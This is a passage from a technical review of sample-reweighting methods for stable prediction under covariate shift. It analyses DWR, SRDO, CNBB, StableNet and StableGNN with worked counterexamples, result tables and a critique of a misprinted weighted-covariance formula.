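The correct value is zero. The first term in the numerator is the leak, which arises because $V$ stands in for the missing $g(S)$. The second term is any error in the coefficients of $S$, scaled by the correlation between $V$ and $S$. Neither term shrinks as $n$ grows, and both depend on correlations that can differ in another environment.

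If $V$ is independent of all the stable variables jointly, then $\mathbb{E}[V g(S)] = \mathbb{E}[V]\,\mathbb{E}[g(S)] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[VS]=0$, so $\hat\beta_V$ is zero even though the model is still wrong. Since nobody knows which features are unstable, Kuang and colleagues propose making all features mutually independent.

### Decorrelated Weighting Regression

Their method, Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), replaces the global balancing loss of 2018, which needed 0/1 features, with one that also takes continuous features:

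$$\mathcal L_B(W) = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{k\ne j}\Bigl(\tfrac1n\sum_i W_i X_{ij}X_{ik} - \tfrac1n\sum_i W_i X_{ij}\cdot\tfrac1n\sum_i W_i X_{ik}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The expression in brackets is the weighted covariance of features $j$ and $k$ when the weights average one. Like the 2018 method, this one fits weights and coefficients together under much the same constraints, but its prediction loss is the weighted squared error, $\sum_i W_i(Y_i - X_i\beta)^2$.

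Kuang and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist as $n$ grows with $p$ fixed. One solution is the product of the features' separate densities divided by their joint density, which makes the features mutually independent. Many other weights also bring the loss to zero, so Kuang and colleagues add a penalty on the squared weights and prove that the solution is unique under certain conditions on the penalties. They prove only that the features become uncorrelated, and rely on experiments for the correlation between $V$ and $g(S)$.

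Those experiments used synthetic data in which half of the features were stable and half were unstable. The outcome was a linear function of the stable features plus the product $S_1S_2S_3$, which the regression omitted. Kuang and colleagues created environments by selecting samples according to a bias rate $r$. When $r$ was positive, they were more likely to keep a sample if an unstable variable was close to the noiseless outcome, $f(S)$. When $r$ was negative, they favored samples where it was close to $-f(S)$. A larger $|r|$ means a stronger spurious correlation. Selecting on $f(S)$ satisfies the stability assumption, which their 2018 experiments mostly violated.

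They trained on one positive value of $r$ and tested on values from −3 to 3, excluding those between −1 and 1. The table compares ordinary least squares (OLS) with DWR at 2,000 samples. The coefficient error is the absolute error summed over the unstable variables, and the stability error is in brackets.

| Features | Training $r$ | Coefficient error on $V$, OLS | DWR | Average prediction error, OLS | DWR |
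|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.243 | 0.052 | 0.486 (0.058) | 0.476 (0.010) |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.568 (0.144) | 0.476 (0.008) |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.426 | 0.260 | 0.523 (0.116) | 0.480 (0.014) |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.532 (0.138) | 0.490 (0.073) |

With ten features and $r=1.7$, increasing the sample size from 1,000 to 4,000 barely changed the OLS error on $V$ (0.331 and 0.338). This is strong evidence that the problem is misspecification, not a shortage of data. The lasso and ridge regression did slightly worse than OLS throughout. DWR's advantage in estimating the coefficients nearly disappeared at 40 features, though its predictions remained more stable.

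DWR predicted worse than the baselines when the test $r$ was above 1.3, close to the training environment. The spurious correlation still holds there, so a model that uses it as a proxy for the missing term predicts better.

The same pattern appeared in real data. Kuang and colleagues predicted PM₁₀, a measure of particulate air pollution, from temperature, humidity, pressure and wind in ten US states, training on one state. DWR did worse than the baselines in states with weather similar to the training state's and better in the most dissimilar states, and its error varied least across states. However, they tuned the method on data from four of the ten states, so it used some information from outside the training state.

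### Three variables that pass every pairwise test

Like the 2018 loss, DWR measures only pairwise correlation, even though its argument requires mutual independence. The following example, calculated for this report, turns the earlier case of two coin flips into a regression to show how large the resulting error can be.

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent fair signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Y = S_1 + S_1S_2$. The unstable variable $V$ equals $S_1S_2$ in 90% of the training data. An analyst regresses $Y$ on $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$, omitting the product. All three features have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another, so each coefficient is just that feature's covariance with $Y$. For $S_1$ this is 1, for $S_2$ it is 0, and for $V$ it is

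$$\mathbb{E}[VY] = \mathbb{E}[V S_1] + \mathbb{E}[V S_1S_2] = 0 + (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.8 .$$

The prediction error is $S_1S_2 - 0.8V$, which is $\pm0.2$ when $V$ agrees with the product and $\pm1.8$ when it doesn't. The mean squared error in training is therefore $0.9\times0.04 + 0.1\times3.24 = 0.36$. In an environment where agreement falls to 10%, the mean squared error rises to $0.1\times0.04 + 0.9\times3.24 = 2.92$.

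Mutual independence would prevent this. Each of the four combinations in which $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ makes up 22.5% of the data, and each of the other four makes up 2.5%. Weighting the first four by 0.556 and the other four by 5 brings all eight to 12.5%. The coefficient of $V$ is then 0, and the squared error is 1 in both environments.

DWR's loss $\mathcal L_B$ doesn't favor these weights over equal weights, which already bring it to zero. Matching higher powers of each feature doesn't help either. Kuang and colleagues first write down an ideal objective that compares $\mathbb{E}[X_j^aX_k^b]$ with $\mathbb{E}[X_j^a]\,\mathbb{E}[X_k^b]$ for all powers $a$ and $b$, but set it aside as infeasible. Equal weights satisfy this objective too, because every power of a sign is either 1 or the sign itself.

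Fitting the weights and coefficients jointly can make the problem worse. If the weights drop every sample in which $V$ disagrees with $S_1S_2$, the features stay pairwise independent and the weighted prediction error falls to zero, with a coefficient of 1 on $V$. This requires a mean squared weight of only 1.11, so a loose limit on the weights would allow it.

| Weights | Pairwise loss | Coefficient of $V$ | Squared error, 90% agreement | Squared error, 10% agreement |
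|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.92 |
| Mutually independent features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only samples where $V=S_1S_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

As in 2018, Kuang and colleagues suggest adding terms such as $S_1S_2$ to the balancing loss. But an analyst who thought of $S_1S_2$ could add it to the regression instead, which would then be correctly specified and predict $Y$ perfectly in both environments without weights. The original objection therefore still applies. Weights are most useful against terms the analyst has not thought of, and a pairwise loss can miss those terms.

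DWR worked in its own experiments, where the omitted term was a product of three variables, probably because of how the data were generated. Selection correlated $V$ with the whole of $f(S)$, including its linear part, so $V$ was also correlated with individual stable variables. Weights that remove these linear correlations favour samples in which $V$ and $f(S)$ disagree, so they also weaken the correlation between $V$ and the omitted product. In the three-variable example, $V$ copies only the omitted term and has no linear correlation with the individual stable variables.

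Kuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction*, acknowledge this gap in the 2018 loss and define a generalised loss that also compares the averages of $k$-way products. In the example, with the signs recoded as 0 and 1, the two-way version of that loss is 0.48 under equal weights and 0 under the independence weights. Their method selects a subsample that imitates a fractional factorial design, an experimental plan that uses only some of the possible combinations. They classify designs by resolution, and resolution 3 guarantees only that every pair of features is balanced. The four combinations with $V=S_1S_2$ form a resolution 3 design. Separating $V$ from a two-way product requires resolution 4, which for three features means using all eight combinations.

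### From collinearity to worst-case error

Shen and colleagues arrive at decorrelation by a different argument. Their concern is collinearity, where some features are nearly linear combinations of others. They write the outcome as

$$y = x^{\top}\bar\beta + \bar\beta_0 + b(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad |b(x)| \le \delta .$$

The linear part is the same in every environment. The term $b(x)$ is whatever a linear model misses, and it may change. Let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary least. They prove that even with unlimited data the error in the coefficients can be as bad as

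$$\|\hat\beta - \bar\beta\|_2 \le \frac{2\delta}{\gamma} + \delta .$$

The error in the slopes is the inverse covariance matrix multiplied by the covariance between the features and $b(x)$. Inverting the matrix divides by its eigenvalues, so a small eigenvalue magnifies a small misspecification. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and the slopes can be wrong by up to $10\delta$. This does little harm in training, because the two features nearly always move together and the errors in their coefficients cancel, but the errors no longer cancel in an environment where the features stop moving together.

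Weighting can raise the smallest eigenvalue to some larger $\tilde\gamma^2$. With weights that average one and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the total error is of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma} + \frac{\sigma}{\tilde\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(x)^2]}{n}} .$$

The first term is bias, which weighting reduces. The second is the effect of noise, which uneven weights increase because they reduce the effective sample size, $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. Shen and colleagues also show that, under a strong form of overlap, there are weights that bring every pairwise covariance as close to zero as desired when $n$ is large. If no weighted correlation among $p$ standardised features exceeds $\xi$, then $\tilde\gamma^2 \ge 1-(p-1)\xi$. For ten features with correlations of at most 0.05, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least 0.55.

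This argument does not identify the problem in the three-variable example, where the covariance matrix is the identity and $\gamma$ is therefore already 1. The omitted product gives $\delta=1$, so the bound allows the error of 0.8. Reducing collinearity keeps correlated features from magnifying small misspecifications, but a large omitted term can cause serious errors even without collinearity. Shen and colleagues' algorithm, however, is designed to do more than their argument requires.

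### The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator

The algorithm, SRDO for short, turns the search for weights into a classification problem:

1. Build an artificial dataset of the same size as the original. For each new row, draw the value of each feature at random from that feature's column, separately from the others. Every feature keeps its own distribution, but the features are now independent.
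2. Label the artificial rows $Z=1$ and the original rows $Z=0$, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a given row is artificial.
3. Give each original sample the weight $w(x) = P(Z=1\mid x)/P(Z=0\mid x)$, then divide by the average weight.
4. Run a weighted regression.

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio in step 3 equals the density of $x$ in the artificial data divided by its density in the original data. This ratio is an importance weight, with the artificial data, whose features are independent, as the test set. In the earlier two-variable example, where $S$ and $V$ agree in 90% of samples, the combination $S=V=1$ makes up 45% of the original rows and 25% of the artificial ones. A perfect classifier gives it a probability of $25/70$ of being artificial, so its weight is $25/45\approx0.556$. The combination $S=1$, $V=0$ gets a weight of $25/5=5$. These are the same weights that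 balanced the example earlier.

For linear regression, the method chooses the weights without using the outcome, so the prediction loss cannot conflict with the balancing as it can in DWR. For logistic regression, Shen and colleagues divide the density ratio by $\tilde p(x)(1-\tilde p(x))$, where $\tilde p(x)$ is the probability predicted by an initial model. They do this because, near that initial solution, the logistic loss behaves like a least-squares loss that already weights each sample by this factor. The factor is close to zero for samples that the initial model predicts confidently, and they suggest ignoring those samples to keep the weights from varying too much.

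SRDO can solve the three-variable example because its artificial data have mutually independent features, but it needs a suitable classifier. In this example, the original and artificial datasets have the same means and pairwise correlations, so a logistic regression on $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ would not distinguish them and would return equal weights. The classifier has to detect the three-way product $S_1S_2V$, but the algorithm's only stated requirement is "a binary classifier".

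Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on synthetic data with ten features in five correlated pairs. They trained at one correlation $\rho$ and averaged the prediction error over test environments with other correlations. The stability error is again in brackets.

| Samples | Training $\rho$ | Coefficient error, OLS | SRDO | Prediction error, OLS | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.528 | 1.402 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
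| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.964 | 2.544 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |
| 500 | 0.9 | 3.241 | 3.421 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 3.168 | 2.762 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

The advantage grows with the correlation, as the theory predicts. At 500 samples, SRDO estimates the coefficients worse than OLS, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the variance that the weights add.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper's misspecification term, $b(X)=Xv$, is itself linear in the features. Here $v$ is the direction in which the training features vary least. The linear model can therefore express the whole relation, with coefficients $\bar\beta+v$. Weighted and unweighted least squares should both converge to those coefficients, which leaves the gap between OLS and SRDO at 10,000 samples unexplained. The experiment as described doesn't test the kind of misspecification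 that makes weights necessary.

The real-data tests don't depend on this construction. In one, Shen and colleagues predicted house prices in King County, Washington, from 16 features. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1919 and tested on six periods of about two decades each, up to 2015. SRDO matched the baselines in the first two periods and did much better in the last four. The other test used WeChat advertising data, split by age as before. The improvement there was moderate, and they suggest this is because the features are less collinear.

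*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved when such methods select the stable variables and compared DWR and SRDO directly. The comparison used ten features and 10,000 samples to test whether each method ranked the five stable features first. When the nonlinear part of the outcome came from a small random neural network and the spurious correlation was strong, DWR failed to find the stable features, and SRDO did much better. DWR performed well when the nonlinear part was the product $S_1S_2S_3/4$. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) likewise describes DWR as best suited to outcomes dominated by a linear function.

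## Moving the weights into deep networks, 2019 to 2021

The linear methods worked on tables whose columns someone had already defined. A photograph consists of pixels, so the network has to compute the features worth balancing, such as the muzzle and the water. It computes them in its representation, the vector of numbers that its last layer turns into class scores.

The earlier balancing methods are hard to apply to the features a deep network learns. These features are continuous, while the 2018 loss requires values of 0 or 1. They also depend on one another in nonlinear ways, which the covariances in DWR can miss. The earlier methods update the weight of every training sample in every round, whereas a network trains on small random batches. Finally, the features change as the network learns, so weights that balance them at one step are out of date by the next.

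### ConvNet with Batch Balancing

He, Shen and Cui tackled the first and third obstacles in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*. Their network, ConvNet with Batch Balancing (CNBB), reduces an image of 64 by 64 pixels to 50 features. A tanh function keeps each feature between −1 and 1, and a quantisation loss pushes it towards one end of that range:

$$L_q = -\sum_{i} \| g(x_i) \|_2^2 ,$$

where $g(x_i)$ is the feature vector of image $i$. The loss is lowest when every entry is −1 or 1, so the network learns features that are nearly binary.

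The balancing loss $L_b$ is the 2018 loss computed over the images in one batch, plus a penalty $\alpha \|W\|_2^2$ on uneven weights. The weights are non-negative and sum to one within the batch.

For each batch, the algorithm computes the features, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the sample weights until $L_b$ stops falling or it reaches a step limit. Next it holds the weights fixed and updates the network, using the weighted classification loss plus a multiple of $L_q$. The following batch starts with fresh weights. The algorithm doesn't use the labels to choose the weights, so it can't lower an image's weight merely because the classifier gets it wrong, as the joint fitting of 2018 could.

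The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the balance between decorrelation and effective sample size. A very large $\alpha$ makes the weights equal and reduces CNBB to an ordinary network with a quantisation loss. According to He and colleagues, an $\alpha$ of zero tends to put nearly all the weight on a few images. They tried nine values between 1,000 and 500,000. In the experiment they plot, the accuracy gain peaked at an intermediate value and shrank as $\alpha$ grew further.

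### The NICO dataset

NICO, a collection of nearly 25,000 images in 19 classes of animals and vehicles, was built to test the method. Each image has a class label and a context label, such as "dog" and "on snow", and each class has nine or ten contexts. Some contexts are backgrounds, and others are attributes or actions, such as "white" or "climbing". The images came from Google and Bing searches for each pair of terms, and people screened the results by hand. An experimenter can train on some contexts and test on others, or let one context dominate the training images of a class.

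He et al. ran four experiments comparing CNBB with the same network without balancing, and with a version that adds batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations within each batch. The "dominant ratio" in the table is the number of images in a class's most common context divided by the average number in its other contexts.

| Experiment | Average gain over plain network (points) | Average gain over the better baseline (points) |
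|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| All contexts in training and test, dominant ratio 5:1 in training and varied in test | 1.22 | 0.39 |
| 3 to 7 contexts in training, all contexts in test | 1.22 | 0.75 |
| 7 contexts in training, 3 new ones in test, dominant ratio varied in training | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The first column lists the gains that He and colleagues report. They describe these as gains over the best baseline, but their accuracies show that they are gains over the plain network. The second column, calculated from the same accuracies, lists the gains over whichever baseline did better in each condition.

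These are small improvements on accuracies between about 34% and 50%. The random split has 2,000 test images, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.1 points and the 0.33-point gain could easily be chance. He and colleagues emphasise that the gain grows with the difference between training and test data. That holds across the four experiments, but within the last one the gain shrank from 1.9 points with balanced training contexts to 1.3 when one context dominated by 5:1.

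Their measure of that difference, the Non-I.I.D. Index, also needs care. For each class, it subtracts the average feature vector of the test images from that of the training images, divides each feature's difference by that feature's standard deviation, and takes the length of the resulting vector. On ten animal classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, the index had a correlation of 0.95 with test error. But a random split of NICO's animals already has an index of 3.85, and the four experiments in the table range only from 3.81 to 4.90. Overfitting is a likelier explanation for the high starting value than the variety of NICO's images, which is the explanation He and colleagues give. A random split draws both sets from the same distribution, so with 50 features and 800 training and 200 test images per class, chance would produce an index of about 0.6. But a network can respond differently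 to images it trained on, which would also help to explain the correlation with test error.

### Measuring nonlinear dependence with random cosines

Zhang and colleagues tried CNBB on ResNet-18 and could not get reasonable results. They blame the quantisation loss, which "harms ResNet significantly". Their own method, StableNet, leaves the features continuous and measures dependence differently.

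Covariance detects only linear dependence. Suppose that $A$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $B=A^2$. Then $A$ determines $B$ completely, but their covariance is zero. Applying a suitable function to each variable first makes the covariance positive. For example, $\sqrt2\cos A$ and $\sqrt2\cos B$ have a covariance of 0.094.

This works in general: two variables are independent exactly when every pair of functions from a rich enough family has zero covariance. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a standard statistical test, checks an infinite family at once through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. Zhang and colleagues rejected it because its cost grows with the batch size. They sample a few functions at random instead, using random Fourier features, which have the form

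$$h(x) = \sqrt2\,\cos(\omega x + \phi), \qquad \omega \sim N(0,1), \quad \phi \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 2\pi).$$

Each draw of $\omega$ and $\phi$ gives one function. For two features $A$ and $B$, StableNet draws five functions $u_1,\dots,u_5$ for $A$ and five functions $v_1,\dots,v_5$ for $B$. It computes the covariance of every $u_a(A)$ with every $v_b(B)$, arranges the 25 results in a matrix $\hat\Sigma_{AB}$, and adds up their squares:

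$$I_{AB} = \| \hat\Sigma_{AB} \|_F^2 .$$

A single function per feature can miss the dependence completely. With $\omega=1$ and $\phi=3\pi/2$, for example, the function of $A$ is $\sqrt2\sin A$, which has zero covariance with any function of $B$. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on independence tests to claim that five functions are enough in practice, but with any fixed number, $I_{AB}$ can be zero for dependent variables. The scale of the features also matters. If a feature varies only within a range of about 0.1, the statistic mainly detects linear correlation, because most of the sampled cosines are almost straight lines over that range.

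StableNet learns sample weights that minimize the sum of $I_{AB}$ over all pairs of features. It therefore targets only pairwise independence and, like earlier pairwise losses, can miss dependence among three or more features.

### The weights in the printed formula

For two quantities $u$ and $v$, the weighted covariance in DWR's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,u\,v] - \mathbb{E}[w\,u]\,\mathbb{E}[w\,v].$$

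The formula printed in the StableNet paper is different. It multiplies $u$ and $v$ by the weight separately and then takes an ordinary covariance:

$$\hat\Sigma_{AB;w} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}\Bigl(w_i u(A_i) - \tfrac1n\sum_j w_j u(A_j)\Bigr)^{T}\Bigl(w_i v(B_i) - \tfrac1n\sum_j w_j v(B_j)\Bigr).$$

In large samples this approaches $\mathbb{E}[w^2uv] - \mathbb{E}[wu]\,\mathbb{E}[wv]$, whose first term contains the squared weight. Only the first formula measures dependence in the weighted data. If $u$ and $v$ are constants $c$ and $d$, neither can depend on the other, and the first formula gives zero, but the printed one gives $cd\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$.

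The error can reverse the ranking of two sets of weights. In the earlier example, a stable and an unstable variable, here each coded as −1 or 1, agree in 90% of the training data.

| Weight if they agree | Weight if they disagree | Agreement after weighting | Covariance under the weights | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.833 | 2.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.556 | 5 | 50% | 0 | −2.22 |

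The weights in the last row make the variables independent, yet their squared value under the printed formula is worse than that of equal weights. The squared value is zero, the best possible, in the middle row, although the variables there still agree three times out of four. Anyone who reimplements StableNet from the paper should therefore include the weight only once in the product. The published accuracies depend on the formula used in the code, so the printed version does not by itself discredit them.

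### Training one batch at a time

StableNet deals with the batch problem by keeping a small memory of earlier features and weights. If $B$ is the batch size, the memory contains $k$ groups of $B$ rows each. Training repeats five steps:

1. Pass a batch of images through the network to get a table of features, $Z_L$, with one row per image.
2. Append the saved groups $Z_{G1},\dots,Z_{Gk}$, which gives $(k+1)B$ rows.
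3. Adjust the $B$ weights of the current batch to reduce the total dependence over all these rows, while the saved weights stay fixed.
4. Update the whole network on the current batch, multiplying each image's classification loss by its weight.
5. Blend the current features and weights into each saved group.

The blending uses a smoothing parameter $\alpha_i$ for each group, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in CNBB:

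$$Z_{Gi}' = \alpha_i Z_{Gi} + (1-\alpha_i) Z_L, \qquad w_{Gi}' = \alpha_i w_{Gi} + (1-\alpha_i) w_L .$$

A larger $\alpha_i$ gives a longer memory. The memory requires storing about $kB$ rows instead of the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues also add a weight-decay penalty. As in CNBB, the labels do not influence the choice of sample weights. After training, the network classifies new images without sample weights.

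The blending averages features from unrelated images, a side effect that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. It combines the first row of a saved group with the first row of the current batch, the second with the second, and so on, so after many batches each saved row is an average over many images. If the network's features stopped changing and $\alpha_i$ were 0.9, the variance of the saved features would settle at $(1-\alpha_i)/(1+\alpha_i)$ of its original value, or about 5%.

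This averaging preserves linear correlations but removes most nonlinear dependence, because averages of many independent vectors are approximately jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero correlation are independent. In the saved rows, $A$ and $A^2$ from the earlier example would look almost independent. A group with a small $\alpha_i$ preserves more of the nonlinear dependence, but it reflects only the last few batches. The long memory can therefore help remove linear correlation across the dataset, but most of the information about nonlinear dependence comes from recent images.

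### More conditions than weights

ResNet-18 produces 512 features, which form $512 \times 511/2 = 130{,}816$ pairs. With five functions per feature, each pair contributes 25 covariances, so the loss contains about 3.27 million covariances. The method can reduce them only by adjusting the weights of the current batch, one per image.

No weights can decorrelate 512 varying features with fewer than 513 samples. If all the features vary and no two of them correlate under the weights, their weighted covariance matrix is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, so it has rank 512. But a covariance matrix computed from $m$ samples has rank at most $m-1$. The argument needs this rank limit because having more conditions than weights doesn't by itself rule out an exact solution.

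StableNet's loss is stricter, reaching zero only if each of a feature's five functions is uncorrelated with every function of every other feature. If the five functions of each feature are linearly independent, this requires at least $5 \times 512 + 1 = 2{,}561$ samples. With batches of 128, the memory would need 20 saved groups. The corresponding minimum for CNBB, which has 50 features, is 51 images in a batch.

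Meeting these minimum requirements doesn't guarantee that non-negative weights with the desired effect exist. In a typical batch, StableNet can reduce the dependence among features but not remove it. Zhang and colleagues mention that calculating the dependence on a random subset of the features makes the task smaller. Using 30% of them would leave about 154 features and 11,781 pairs.

### Accuracy on PACS, VLCS and NICO

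Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on NICO and two established image collections, PACS and VLCS. PACS has seven classes in four styles (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). VLCS has five classes of photos from four older datasets. Each PACS style and each VLCS source dataset serves as an environment, but none of the methods in the table below requires environment labels. All methods used ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet for PACS and VLCS and randomly initialized for NICO.

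In the standard test, a network trains on three environments of roughly comparable size and is tested on the fourth. In the "unbalanced" test, one of the three training environments supplies about five times as many images as each of the others. In the "unbalanced and flexible" test, the dominant environment and the test environment also vary from class to class.

The table gives the accuracies published in 2021, in per cent. The competing methods are RSC, which regularises training to discourage overfitting to the training environments; JiGen, which also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images; and DG-MMLD, which clusters the training images into presumed environments.

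| Test | Dataset | Plain ResNet-18 | Rival | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PACS | 79.90 | 85.15 (RSC) | 84.69 |
| Standard | VLCS | 72.48 | 76.18 (DG-MMLD) | 77.65 |
| Unbalanced | PACS | 72.93 | 76.06 (RSC) | 79.66 |
| Unbalanced | VLCS | 61.54 | 64.54 (JiGen) | 67.99 |
| Unbalanced and flexible | PACS | 39.02 | 42.65 (DG-MMLD) | 45.14 |
| Unbalanced and flexible | VLCS | 73.77 | 78.96 (DG-MMLD) | 79.15 |
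| Unbalanced and flexible | NICO | 51.71 | 57.59 (RSC) | 59.76 |

StableNet beat the plain network by 4.8 to 8.1 points. Its lead over the rivals was smaller, and on the standard PACS test StableNet was half a point behind RSC. The NICO figures aren't comparable with CNBB's, which came from a smaller network and different splits. The models released with the code, in the repository *StableNet*, average slightly higher on the unbalanced test (80.1% on PACS and 68.5% on VLCS), though according to its documentation the settings need careful tuning. For most of the rivals, Zhang and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which were chosen for other tests.

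In the unbalanced test, each class makes up the same proportion of every environment. An image's style therefore does not help predict its class, so the test does not reproduce the problem of the dogs in water. StableNet's gain on this test must have another cause, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to subtle correlations between relevant and irrelevant features, which they do not identify.

The flexible test is closer to the motivating example. On PACS, the training images of dogs were 350 cartoons, 70 paintings and 70 photos, and the training images of guitars were 167 photos, 33 cartoons and 33 sketches. Cartoon style was therefore correlated with the label "dog" in training, but all the test dogs were sketches. Plain ResNet-18 classified only 39% of the test images correctly.

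If the weights work by removing this correlation, StableNet's lead might depend on how strong the correlation is. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same test environments and a milder imbalance of 3:1:1. StableNet's lead over ResNet-18 grew from 6.1 to 9.0 points on PACS and shrank from 5.4 to 3.4 on VLCS. The milder version also had more training images, so neither change isolates the effect of the correlation. They examined stronger spurious correlations on MNIST-M, a set of digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds.

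Zhang and colleagues provided the most informative evidence about the mechanism by changing one part of StableNet at a time in experiments on NICO. Accuracy fell when they removed the random Fourier features, so that the weights could reduce only linear correlation. Accuracy rose when they sampled more Fourier functions. Both results suggest that nonlinear dependence between image features matters. Results varied noticeably without the memory. Enlarging the memory raised accuracy slightly and greatly reduced the variation.

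The StableNet experiments didn't include a test with the weights shuffled among the samples. Shuffling would keep the weights equally uneven but break their connection with the features. This would show how much of the gain comes from decorrelation and how much from uneven weighting itself, which adds noise to training. StableNet's saliency maps offer indirect support for decorrelation, since they highlight mostly the dog in the dog photographs.

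### Graphs and recorded speech

StableNet decorrelates every pair of features, including pairs that describe the same object. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-Of-Distribution Graphs* that this can be a mistake. They study graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. A nitro group consists of one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms, and it makes a molecule likely to cause mutations. The network may represent the nitrogen and the oxygen in separate features. Those features correlate because the atoms belong to one group, and this correlation remains the same in every environment. Reweighting should instead remove the correlation between the nitro group and structures such as carbon rings, which are also common in mutagenic molecules but don't determine whether a molecule is mutagenic.

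Their method, StableGNN, therefore groups the features before balancing them. One part of the network computes a representation $Z$ of every node. Another part assigns nodes to clusters:

$$S = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{GNN}_{\text{pool}}(A, F)\bigr),$$

where $A$ records which nodes are linked, $F$ contains the node features, and each row of $S$ gives one node's probabilities of belonging to each cluster. The network then aggregates the node representations within each cluster into a single vector and places the cluster vectors in a fixed order. Fan and colleagues prove that the clusters then have the same meaning in different graphs.

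StableGNN learns sample weights that reduce the dependence between these cluster vectors and leave the dependence within each vector alone. It measures dependence with HSIC, which can compare whole vectors. Grouping also leaves far fewer pairs to compare, since ten clusters form only 45.

In a synthetic example, the label depends on whether a graph contains a small pattern shaped like a house. Most training graphs with a house also contain a star. An ordinary graph network concentrated on the star, while StableGNN concentrated on the house. Fan and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing methods on synthetic data and eight real datasets. But the argument depends on the learned clusters matching meaningful parts of the graph. If one cluster combines the house with the star, no sample weights can separate them, because the loss does not include dependence within a cluster.

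Later researchers adapted deep stable learning to other kinds of data. Fei, Luo and colleagues added a weighted HSIC loss to a recommendation system in *Stable and Adaptive Fusion for Multi-domain Multi-task Recommendation*. In *Generalized Fake Audio Detection via Deep Stable Learning*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied StableNet's procedure to detectors of synthetic speech, and they print the same weighted covariance, including the squared weights. They trained four detectors on a 2019 dataset and tested them on its evaluation set and on two 2021 evaluation sets, which contain recordings altered by telephone lines or audio compression. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech.

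The weights lowered the error in all twelve comparisons. For a detector called AASIST-L, it fell from 1.26% to 1.14% on the 2019 set, from 11.44% to 8.02% on the telephone set and from 22.40% to 19.67% on the compressed set. But Wang and colleagues tried decorrelating four different selections of features in this detector, and these figures are for the best one, which included only the features describing the sound's spectrum. The other three each lowered the error on the compressed set but raised it on at least one other set. Decorrelating all the features, for example, raised the 2019 error to 1.55%.

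## What the theory of 2021 and 2022 proves, and what it assumes

By 2021, researchers had tried sample weights on photographs, graphs and tables of data, but nobody had proved which features a weighted model uses. The 2018 theorem established only that balancing weights exist. Xu and colleagues presented a proof at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. They treat the method as feature selection in three steps: learning weights that make the features independent, running a weighted linear regression, and selecting every feature with a nonzero coefficient.

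### The minimal stable variable set

The 2018 definition of stable variables refers to every environment, including those nobody has seen. Xu and colleagues define theirs from the training distribution alone. A set of features $S$ is a stable variable set if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X],$$

so that once $S$ is known, the remaining features don't change the average outcome. The full list of features always qualifies. A minimal stable variable set is one from which no feature can be dropped.

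The definition of the minimal stable variable set concerns only the outcome's average. Suppose a patient's expected recovery time depends only on age, and the choice of clinic affects only how widely recovery times vary. The minimal stable variable set then contains age alone. The Markov boundary, a related idea from causal discovery, is the smallest set of features that, once known, makes the whole distribution of the outcome independent of the rest, so it would also contain the clinic. Most algorithms for finding a Markov boundary test for conditional independence, which is very hard to do reliably. Xu and colleagues suggest that reweighting could approximate the boundary without such tests.

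A minimal set always exists, since one can keep dropping features until no more can be dropped. It is unique if every combination of possible feature values has positive density in training. To see why, suppose that features $A$ and $B$ are enough to give the average outcome, and that $A$ and $C$ are also enough. Changing $B$ alone has no effect on the average, because $A$ and $C$ determine it. Changing $C$ alone has no effect either, because $A$ and $B$ determine it. If all combinations occur, the average must depend only on $A$. Without positive density, uniqueness can fail. A table that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit has two minimal sets, and so would a photo collection in which every dog is in water and every cat is on land.

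If the test data differ from the training data only by covariate shift, and contain no feature values absent from training, then $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is the same function in both. It is also the best predictor under squared loss or, for a yes/no outcome, cross-entropy. A set of features can express this function if and only if it is a stable variable set. The minimal stable variable set is therefore the smallest set of features that allows the best prediction in all such environments.

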